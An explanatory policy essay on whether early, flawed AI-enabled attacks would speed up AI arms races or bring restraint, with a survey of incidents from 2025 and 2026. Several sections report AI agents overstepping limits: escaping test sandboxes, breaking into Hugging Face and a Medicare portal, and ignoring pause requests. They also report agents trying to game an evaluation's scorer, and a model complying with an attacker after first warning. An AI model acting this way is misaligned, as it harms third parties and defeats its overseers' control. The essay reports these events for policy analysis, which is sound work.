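# AI arms races after early, flawed AI-enabled attacks

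## What early, flawed attacks and arms races are

People can use artificial intelligence (AI) to carry out attacks, and AI systems acting on their own can do damage nobody ordered. States and companies are competing to build and use the strongest systems. An early attack, frightening but much weaker than later ones could be, might slow or speed up that competition.

Suppose an attacker uses AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) to attack the computers behind one country's card payments, hospital bookings and benefit offices. Services fail for a week. Then the agents make mistakes, defenders find them and shut them out, and services return to normal. Officials in every rival capital now have roughly the same facts. They could decide that the technology is more dangerous than they had believed and slow their own AI work until they can control it, or they could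 reason that if a mediocre system can disrupt a country for a week, somebody will soon have a better one, and they should build it first.

### Three kinds of attack

An early, flawed attack is one in which people using AI, or AI agents acting by themselves, cause visible harm that falls well short of what a more capable or reliable system could do. The fault may lie in the system, which might lose track of its task or make up a password, or in the people, who might pick a poor target or leave traces. The public sees only the limited harm, and many people won't imagine what a better system could have done. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a post on an effective altruism forum, predicts that such an attempt will look amateurish, perhaps even adorable, like a small child's threat to kill someone. After a near miss, some observers conclude that disaster was close, while others conclude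 that the worriers were exaggerating.

Some attacks would be deliberate misuse by a state, for instance by an intelligence service that uses AI to attack another country's networks. The victim can then threaten, punish or bargain with that state, provided it can manage attribution, which means establishing who or what caused the attack and whether anyone intended it.

Criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups could also misuse AI deliberately. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, treat the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as the product of the number of attempts, the success rate and the severity of a successful attack. They think AI help with planning will probably raise the first two. They are less sure about severity, because someone still has to carry out the plan physically. Techniques can spread quickly among such groups even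 without AI. The paper cites drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023.

An AI agent can also take harmful action that neither its developer nor its user authorized. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests, according to a report by Ben Hayum for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways that people cannot reliably stop. If a company can still switch its agents off, the incident is an accident, possibly a serious one, but not a loss of control.

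These categories are hard to tell apart in practice. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, described on the 80,000 Hours podcast how someone could release a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, just to steal passwords, and have it spread and cause many other problems. The author's intent may stop mattering at that point, though it still matters a great deal to the affected government, which may have to respond before it knows what it is dealing with. If officials blame a rival state for the work of a runaway agent, they will arm against a state that was not involved.

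### Warning shots and Sputnik moments

A warning shot is an event that makes the danger of a much larger future disaster plain to many people. The online explainer *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the term's first use in AI safety writing to AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, which describes how people could lose the ability to steer society as AI systems gain influence. The explainer gives the example of an AI system that tries to take over a data centre and fails before it does much harm.

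The term "warning shot" is used in very different ways. The EA Forum reserves it for a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) by making people more worried about future catastrophes. Oddly, this definition excludes an attack that terrifies everybody and sets off a reckless race, since such an attack would not have reduced the risk. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, avoids this problem by separating whether a warning shot occurs from whether it succeeds, meaning that it leads to effective action.

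The amount of harm an event does is a poor guide to whether anyone acts. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) collects cases from other technologies. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did too little harm to measure, yet for decades afterwards no company began building a new nuclear power plant in the United States. The accident was not the only cause, since regulation was already tightening and utilities had already cancelled many plants. Covid-19 killed millions and may have started in a laboratory, but by the end of 2023 it had led to no significant change in policy on risky virus research. Opposition to genetically modified crops rose sharply in Europe after mad cow disease, which had little to do with those crops.

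The phrase "Sputnik moment" comes from the Soviet satellite of 1957. AI Impacts describes it as an event that makes people agree they must act, especially when a country realises that its competitors can do something it cannot. After a Sputnik moment, people try to catch up because they fear that the other side has the technology, whereas after a warning shot they fear the technology itself.

Writers mix up warning shots and Sputnik moments. *Warning shots*, another post in the same community, uses Sputnik as its example of a warning shot. This makes some sense, because a single attack could be a warning shot to one audience and a Sputnik moment to another. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, describes a hypothetical terrorist who uses AI to make a devastating bioweapon. The AI companies respond that the real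 danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must now rush to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. The scenario comes from people who want development to stop, but the companies' reply is easy to imagine.

### Arms race or technology race

In an arms race, rivals build up military capability unusually fast, each largely in response to the other. According to the political scientist Michael Wallace, writing in 1979, military spending historically grew by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 per cent, sometimes by 20 to 25. He counted a buildup as an arms race only if two or more countries with roughly comparable capabilities increased spending this fast at the same time, and if their rivalry, rather than domestic politics, drove the increase.

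A technology race is a contest to reach a new capability first, where being first is worth much more than being second. It need not involve armies or weapons.

AI has features of both. Armed forces want it for targeting, planning and cyber operations, and they watch what their rivals do with it. But the best general-purpose models at any given time, known as frontier AI, come mainly from private companies that sell them widely. A rival looking at a new data centre cannot easily tell what it is for. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the civilian and military uses of AI are so entangled that inspectors could tell them apart only by learning military and economic secrets.

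How much a technology race matters depends on what the winner gains. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* uses the name "Decisive Strategic Advantage AI" for a system that would let its owner dominate the world. Nobody expects nuclear or biological weapons to guarantee such dominance, and the hope of it sets the AI race apart. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI could provide it. Fearon argues that even a state with a huge AI-driven lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, because it could neither count on destroying all the rival's weapons in a first strike nor build a perfect defence against them. If Fearon is right, a state could survive coming second, and the case for rushing is much weaker. But leaders act on what they believe the winner would gain, and an attack could change those beliefs without changing the actual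 gains.

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) counts two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The US defence department openly seeks a government-owned "AI Arsenal" to secure a lasting strategic advantage. According to *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), Chinese policymakers also increasingly treat AI as a matter of military superiority and regime security. Smaller powers mostly cannot compete at the frontier, but AI weapons are tested in their wars, and Kempkey and colleagues think these tests probably speed up military AI competition among the great powers.

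AI companies have their own reasons not to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that American labs and policymakers fear China would take the lead if only the United States slowed down.

Scharre thinks "arms race" is the wrong phrase. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he compared AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, a general-purpose technology that armies adopt along with everyone else. He cited Bloomberg Government's finding that the 2020 US defence budget included about $5 billion for AI research and development, or 0.7 per cent of the total. When he spoke to Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours in October 2025, he put the share at about 1 per cent and said, "That's not even a priority." He sees a contest to adopt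 AI. Leading American labs might be six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, but if the US military is five or ten years behind the frontier in using AI, that lead doesn't matter on the battlefield.

The figure needs updating, though it is hard to say by how much. In its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), the Department of War requests $58.5 billion for AI and a joint command-and-control network, about 4 per cent of a $1.45 trillion budget. Of that, $46 billion is for the AI Arsenal. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding to Regular*, this money is in a separate package that relies on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense* reports that the White House budget director, Russell Vought, said on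 5 December 2026 that reconciliation was no longer the plan, though the administration still hopes to reach its total by other means. Without the $46 billion, $12.5 billion remains, again about 1 per cent of the budget.

Wallace looked at growth in all military spending, not AI's share of the budget. If Congress grants the whole US request, spending would be 44 per cent above the 2026 level, far over the 10 per cent threshold. That still would not make it an AI arms race, because aircraft and ships each get more of the money than AI does. Wallace's definition also requires a second country to increase its spending in response to the first.

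The better reply to Scharre is that defence budgets measure the wrong contest, since most AI investment is private. Scharre noted this in 2021 and reasonably took it as further evidence that the competition is not an *arms* race. But companies competing to build frontier AI are in a technology race regardless of what the Pentagon spends, and a lead of a few months that matters little to an army could matter a great deal if the next system helps build the one after it. Scharre also accepts that states face a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe, so the rival responds. His objection is therefore a good reason to ask whether an attack would speed up the contest to put AI into armies or the contest to build stronger AI.

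Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, objects to the word "race" for a different reason. Grace concedes that people are plainly going fast, but argues that going fast may not be good even for the one who does it, in which case "race" is misleading.

### The hypothesis as a chain

The claim that an early, flawed attack would set off a dangerous race consists of five claims: an attack happens, people with power read it as proof of what AI can do, their governments and firms speed up, rivals speed up in response, and danger ends up higher than it would have been without the attack.

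If p₁ is the probability of the first step, and p₂ to p₅ are the probabilities of each later step given that all the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole chain is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅. If each of these is 70 per cent, the whole chain has a probability of about 17 per cent. Once an attack has happened, the first step is certain and the probability rises to 24 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. There may also be several attacks. If there were five, each with an independent 24 per cent chance of setting off the rest of the chain, the chance that at least one would do so is about 75 per cent. Independence is a bad assumption here, because a government that panicked or stayed calm after one attack will probably remember that when the next one happens.

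Any step between a flawed attack and an arms race can fail to happen. The public may not be alarmed by an attack that looks clumsy. Officials may take the attack as proof that AI is unreliable and lose interest in expanding its use. A government may spend its money on defenses that threaten nobody, such as patching hospital computers. Rivals may hold back if a common limit on speed or risk already binds all of them, because then no one falls behind by obeying it.

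The last link could fail even if everybody speeds up. Much depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, for a given effort. If faster progress mostly helps defenders find and fix their own weak points, a race might leave everyone harder to attack. Experts also disagree about whether speed is dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long, murky period in which states misjudge each other's AI, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage answers in the same collection that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety.

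## The AI-enabled attacks of 2025 and 2026

The first link in that chain, an attack, has already happened several times. Between September 2025 and the summer of 2026, people used AI to break into companies and government agencies, and AI agents broke into others without anyone telling them to. The AI's successes in these attacks could encourage an arms race, though its mistakes could discourage one.

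### Attacks that people ordered

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noticed a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into other people's networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic could confirm only "a handful" of successful break-ins.

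By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, such as looking for weaknesses, breaking in and sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the major steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours emptying a database, and the human spent five to twenty minutes. People therefore accounted for 1 to 14 per cent of the time in these examples, which makes Anthropic's estimate at least plausible. The group relied mostly on standard, freely available hacking tools, so the method should be easy to copy.

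Claude also made things up. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check everything it told them, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Nobody knows how many of the same 30 targets a team of human hackers would have got into, so the handful of successes is not necessarily another sign of weakness.

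The public evidence for Anthropic's account is thin. A security blogger at mbgsec (2025) complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that other defenders could check, and reasonably asked why Chinese spies would use Claude when they have plenty of Chinese models. The attribution rests on the word of a company that also promotes its AI for cyber defence. The campaign may well have happened as Anthropic describes, but a government that wanted to retaliate would need stronger evidence.

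The other large misuse case had no known state backing. According to the Israeli start-up Gambit Security, one attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of citizens' records. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* dates the campaign from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. Mexico has about 130 million people, so if the figure is right, many of them must have more than one record in the stolen data.

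Gambit's account also warrants caution. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) points out that Gambit released its first findings together with the news that it had raised $61 million. Some of the supposed victims also dispute the account. The state government of Jalisco said the attacker had reached only federal networks, and the national electoral institute said it had suffered no recent breach, according to the technology site Dataconomy.

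If Gambit is broadly right, AI let one person steal from a large part of a national government, and attacks like that make other governments want better AI of their own. But the target was poorly secured, with at least 20 security flaws by Gambit's count. The attacker also carelessly left long conversations with Claude where Gambit's researchers could find them. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, quotes the finding that Claude first warned the user about malicious intent, then complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. That compliance was the model's most obvious fault, and it helped the attacker.

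### A model that alarmed governments without an attack

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic alarmed governments, though no attack was involved, when it withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic planned to let defenders use it first. TechRadar's article on the Mexican breach, *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in 'a significant evolution in offensive capability'*, mentions that big companies might soon get Mythos to patch their own software. Anthropic still restricts the current version, Mythos 5.2, to approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research, as it explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Everyone else gets the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, under the name Fable.

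A demonstration like this may encourage competition more than a real attack does. Investigators can find the mistakes in an attack, whereas a list of newly discovered security flaws contains only successes. Foreign governments also learned that a private American company had an ability they lacked. Mistakes came later, when a successor called Mythos 5 got onto the real internet.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

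The most elaborate attack of 2026 began in July, when OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but some of them reached the internet, made contact with each other and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

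OpenAI gave access to three outside investigators, two from the AI evaluator METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, where they left more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

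The agents were trying to pass the test, but many had tasks that nobody could solve in the required way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any of its models, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the exercises. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would catch them cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI had never put the second check in place and they could have handed in their flags on the first night.

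The agents' actions along the way are still alarming. They used software flaws that the makers did not know about. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also organised themselves, with one agent handing out hundreds of assignments and others risking failure at their own tasks so that the group could learn something. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things no single agent could have. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers.

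Parts of the effort went badly, though. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a timeline in which Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over five days, and OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that various attempted exploits failed. Agents blocked each other's work and ignored requests to pause. They were also too ready to take orders from one another. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and stopped, then another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. But these failures are less comforting than they would be in human burglars, because an agent loses very little when an attempt fails.

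Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. The agents' incompetence didn't end the attack, and the investigators can't tell whether the agents would otherwise have found a way to fool the scorer.

The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with the company's public models. When the company set out to analyse the attack, the first commercial AI models it tried refused to help, because their safeguards could not tell a victim studying an attack from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. Governments that already want AI under their own control could easily take the episode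 as a reason to build it.

The investigators acknowledge that their investigation has weaknesses. OpenAI set the dates it covered, agreed the questions with them and could redact non-public information. The three investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. The numbers of agents and messages are probably about right, but the account of what the agents were thinking deserves more doubt.

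OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agreed and added that it might be the last one we get.

### Other break-ins that nobody ordered

The news about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its own test runs. It found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations, and in August it found a fourth, from January 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the first three to a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but it did.

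Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from one of them to get further into a security company. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then worked out that the company was real and stopped.

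These cases add little to the evidence of AI's power. Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, although the two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Its judgement was much worse than its hacking. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong. It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026.

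Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September it changed its mind and blamed two faults in the models: they read the evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and they were reckless. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated exercise modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models' rate is still dreadful, but a company in a hurry could take the improvement as a reason to build the next model sooner, so evidence of unreliability does not always discourage a race.

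Other testers had similar trouble. The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. The news agency AAP reported 17 such actions. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

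In all the Anthropic cases, and at Hugging Face, people had at least told the models to hack something, but the breach of an Australian government website started with a question about medical spending. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching the subject broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, after the portal blocked its access to some information. According to OpenAI's email to the government, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

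Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggests that this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. That can be true only if attacks directed by humans are excluded, since Anthropic and Gambit both describe AI breaking into government agencies months earlier. The portal was an old system outside the main Medicare network, so breaking in took no great skill. The worrying part is that an agent with a harmless research task treated a refusal as something to get around, which gives governments good reason to hesitate before letting such agents into their own networks.

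### How long it took to find out

The public usually heard about these incidents weeks or months later.

| Incident | When it happened | When those responsible, or the firm whose AI it was, knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage campaign | Detected mid-September 2025 | Anthropic: mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 |
| Mexican agencies | Late December 2025 to mid-February 2026 | Attacker still unidentified | 25 February 2026 |
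| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | OpenAI: by 12 August | 24 September 2026 |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026 | OpenAI: 20 July | 16 July 2026; OpenAI's role 21 July |
| First three Anthropic test cases | From April 2026 | Anthropic: 24 July | 30 July 2026 |
| Fourth Anthropic test case | January 2026 | Anthropic: August | September 2026 |

The government's own systems had not detected the Medicare breach, and OpenAI's warning was delayed partly for clerical reasons. OpenAI waited about a month after documenting the breach, then emailed a public address for security tips. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare first saw the message almost 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

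OpenAI had warning signs well before the Hugging Face attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board. They decided they did not need to stop the test. Three weeks later, according to unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face attack only well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI knew about it.

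Sometimes a company knew about an incident and did not disclose it. OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, but OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees said that executives had pressed them to stay silent. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so, but that denial does not cover its executives. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

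Attribution matters most for an arms race. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it had already reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know whose AI was responsible or whether a person was directing it. OpenAI didn't know either. The answer came within days because OpenAI found the evidence in its own records and admitted responsibility. An intelligence agency that lost control of its agents in a secret test would have strong reasons to say nothing. If the victim were a rival country's defence ministry, officials there might assume for days, or much longer, that the attack was deliberate.

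### Harm so far

Apart from the Mexican breach, the attacks have done little known harm compared with ordinary hacking. Nobody has reported that the Medicare agent took any patient's data. Cyprus Mail lists earlier Australian cases, including the theft of data on about 9.7 million people from the insurer Medibank in 2022 and on 12.9 million from the prescription service MediSecure in 2024.

No AI-enabled attack so far has caused mass casualties, and no government has treated one as an act of war. The Chinese campaign is the only case in which a specific state has been accused, and it was espionage, which states have long tolerated from one another. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were accidents by American companies that mostly harmed other companies. The one foreign government that found an American AI agent in its files was a US ally.

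## Why an attack may bring restraint or more competition

The attacks of 2025 and 2026 did so little visible damage that their political effect depended mostly on how people explained them. For an attack to change policy, people have to notice the harm, conclude that AI was involved, decide who or what was behind it and agree on a remedy, and then someone with power has to adopt that remedy. After a worse attack, people would argue less about the harm, but they could still disagree widely about the other steps. Whether the result is restraint or more competition probably depends most on who gets the blame and which remedy is most readily available.

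### From harm to more competition

An attack shows other governments that AI works as a weapon. The attacker's mistakes do little to weaken that evidence, because an official who hears that an AI made up passwords can reasonably expect the next version to make up fewer.

Victims may also want more AI to defend themselves. After the attack on Hugging Face, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI and crypto czar, said that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models handle, because refusing only makes the United States less competitive. ECNS's *U.S.' restriction on Chinese open-source models access could risk falling behind rivals* (2026) reports both remarks. ECNS is a Chinese state news site with a motive to publicize such criticism, but the two men had a point, since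 American models did refuse to help the victim. However, a model that stops refusing defenders will also help attackers.

Defensive AI can also worsen the security dilemma, because software that finds weak points in one country's hospital computers will find the same weak points in another's. Backup generators and trained repair crews don't create this problem. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, warns that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, and treats resilience as part of competing well.

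If the public blames a foreign state for an attack, it can direct its anger at that state and leave the AI industry alone, whether or not the state is guilty. *If Anyone Builds It* recalls that the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by toppling the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse.

Governments also tend to respond to attacks with secrecy and emergency powers. Secrecy keeps outside researchers from learning how the AI failed, and it encourages rivals to assume the worst about what the victim is building in response. Emergency powers can lead to either restraint or more competition. Three days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a bipartisan bill that would make the top AI companies build a shutdown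 switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it.

At the extreme, a government could take over its country's leading AI projects. That would end the race among domestic companies and make it easier to slow down. But the government would still have foreign competitors and would have taken over the projects during a security crisis, so it probably wouldn't choose to slow down.

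### From harm to restraint

An attack could also turn the public against AI itself. According to *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*, a September 2026 article in the progressive outlet Common Dreams, repeated polls show that Americans oppose runaway AI and the unregulated building of data centres. This opposition may not lead to laws, however, because people who dislike AI may still care more about prices or health care when they vote.

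Self-interest could make leaders cautious. Politicians can survive most disasters that happen to other people, but an AI that nobody controls threatens their own power and possibly their lives. This hasn't made every leader cautious. Common Dreams reports that President Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, which he said the country had. A leader that confident won't worry much about an accident.

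Courts and legislatures can act against a company even if the leader is unconcerned. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, blames OpenAI by listing its decisions: to build the system, to set the goals and conditions of the test, and not to switch on the safeguards. A lawyer could turn that list into a lawsuit with few changes, but courts cannot act against a foreign intelligence service in the same way.

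Finally, rivals might suffer the same harm. If an attack spreads back into the attacker's own country, or exploits a flaw in software that everybody uses, both governments would benefit from a common rule.

### Policy windows and focusing events

In a 1984 book about the US Congress, the American political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how events turn into policy. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, Kingdon described three mostly independent streams. The problem stream carries the issues competing for officials' attention. The policy stream carries solutions that people inside and outside government have worked out, often years earlier. The political stream includes the public mood and who holds office. The three can briefly come together in what Kingdon called a policy window, when officials face a pressing problem,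 have a solution ready and see a political advantage in adopting it. Policy entrepreneurs, his term for people who have spent years promoting one solution, try to attach it to whatever problem has just opened the window.

After a serious AI attack, a general who has long wanted AI cyber weapons and a senator who has long wanted to license AI companies would each propose a plan. If Kingdon is right, the better-prepared plan has an advantage even if it has little to do with what went wrong.

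Some windows open because of a sudden disaster, which Kingdon called a focusing event. Thomas Birkland's *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) defines a potential focusing event more narrowly, as one that is rare, does harm or suggests that harm is possible, affects a particular community, and becomes known to the public and elites at the same time. The Medicare breach did not meet the last condition, because OpenAI knew about it roughly six weeks before the public did. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell how much attention an event will get until afterwards, and he usually looks at the two years that follow.

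Birkland now thinks that big events become symbols, which people interpret to suit their goals, though he once thought that a disaster made its own causes clear. The 11 September hijackers got weapons through airport security and entered cockpits through doors that did not lock. Congress eventually dealt with both problems, but the first big law was the Patriot Act, a bundle of criminal-justice measures, many of which the political right had wanted for years. The official commission on the attacks did not report until 2004, long after the main decisions.

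Legislators also favor measures they have the power to enact. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, Americans blamed guns, video games, parents and much else. Congress settled on harsher penalties and money for school security, which it could legislate. With AI, competition can start sooner than restraint because it needs fewer people's consent. A president can order the armed forces and intelligence agencies to speed up their AI work within days, whereas binding private companies usually takes a new law, and binding a rival country takes a treaty.

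Several small incidents may have more effect than one, because a single event can look like a fluke. Kingdon interviewed transport experts over several years, and they mentioned aviation accidents only in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego and a crash in Chicago within months of each other. The anthrax letters likewise made the 2001 hijackings more unsettling. By that logic, the 2026 break-ins by different companies' agents should have mattered more together than any one of them would have alone.

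Kingdon's theory explains past decisions better than it predicts new ones. DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge complaints that researchers have applied it loosely and defined its main terms inconsistently. They count 334 articles that applied the theory between 2014 and 2022, and most of the countries studied were in Europe or North America. Kingdon's own work was on American health and transport policy. The theory is a decent guide to how the US government might respond to an attack, but it has been tested much less on China.

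### Eight criteria for a warning shot

The LessWrong post that separates a warning shot's occurrence from its success, published in August 2026, tries to judge future events in advance. It proposes eight criteria:

- The event is likely to happen.
- It happens early enough for people to respond.
- It is visceral, so that it makes a strong impression.
- It is sudden. If harm grows slowly, people get used to it.
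- It is unexpected enough that people can't write it off as bad luck.
- People attribute it to AI, whether or not they are right.
- It causes a backlash, meaning hostility to further AI development.
- A well-worked-out policy is available, with advocates in a position to push it.

An AI-caused pandemic would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, so it meets the emotional criteria well. The first big problem is tracing it to AI. Researchers still dispute the origin of Covid-19, and even where the 1918 influenza began is unsettled. A virus designed with AI might carry no sign of AI's role. The AI company might find the incriminating conversations if it had kept them, but it would also have to be willing to tell the authorities, and an attacker could have spread the work over several accounts and models. Governments might also be too busy with the pandemic to deal with AI development, which could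 continue. And because AI would probably help to fight the disease, people would have a good reason to want more AI.

Military uses of AI are the least likely to provoke a backlash. The post's main example is Maven, an American system with an estimated 80,000 users that combines data from many sensors to help find targets. Image-recognition AI reportedly made targeting ten times faster, and language models then made it another five times faster. Commanders who see these gains have little reason to become hostile to AI. The public sees very little of the work, because much of it is secret and it has grown gradually since 2017. If a rival caught up, commanders would want to get ahead again.

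The same goes for robots. Ukraine's general staff credits them with cutting casualties by up to 30 per cent, and people who see machines destroyed in place of soldiers will ask for more machines. Better drone software could impress officials if, say, one upgraded drone could beat ten ordinary ones, but most governments would respond by buying it. Only governments that were far behind and knew it would be likely to object. Armed robots used against a crowd at home might cause revulsion, but people could easily blame the police or the manufacturer rather than the AI developers.

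This is the most convincing part of the framework, and it applies to flawed attacks too. A defence ministry would see an AI weapon that hits half its targets as a success it can improve on.

Attacks on infrastructure fall in between. They are likely, and they make an impression if they interrupt daily life. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. The company shut the pipeline, drivers panicked and queued for petrol, and the White House got involved, although the attackers never touched the pipeline's controls. The 2015 hack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians was technically harder, but the power came back within hours and few people outside the security field remember it.

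People have expected cyberattacks for years, so another may surprise nobody unless it is unusually destructive. AI involvement should be fairly easy to establish, since investigators can look at how fast the attack was carried out or ask the company whose model was used. Under the framework, most of the reaction would probably go into AI for defence, though this could change if attacks continued until people stopped believing that AI defence worked. A foreign attack during a wider crisis would make restraint less likely, because the public would direct its hostility at the foreign country.

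The paper favours a halt to frontier AI development and counts a warning shot as successful only if it leads to action on that scale, though most people would count a law requiring safer tests as some kind of success. The paper also leaves the eighth criterion out of its grading, on the grounds that it depends little on the type of event. That seems wrong, because a state hit by a foreign attack already has an army and a defence budget, while a state hit by a company's runaway AI agents may have no public body with the power to intervene.

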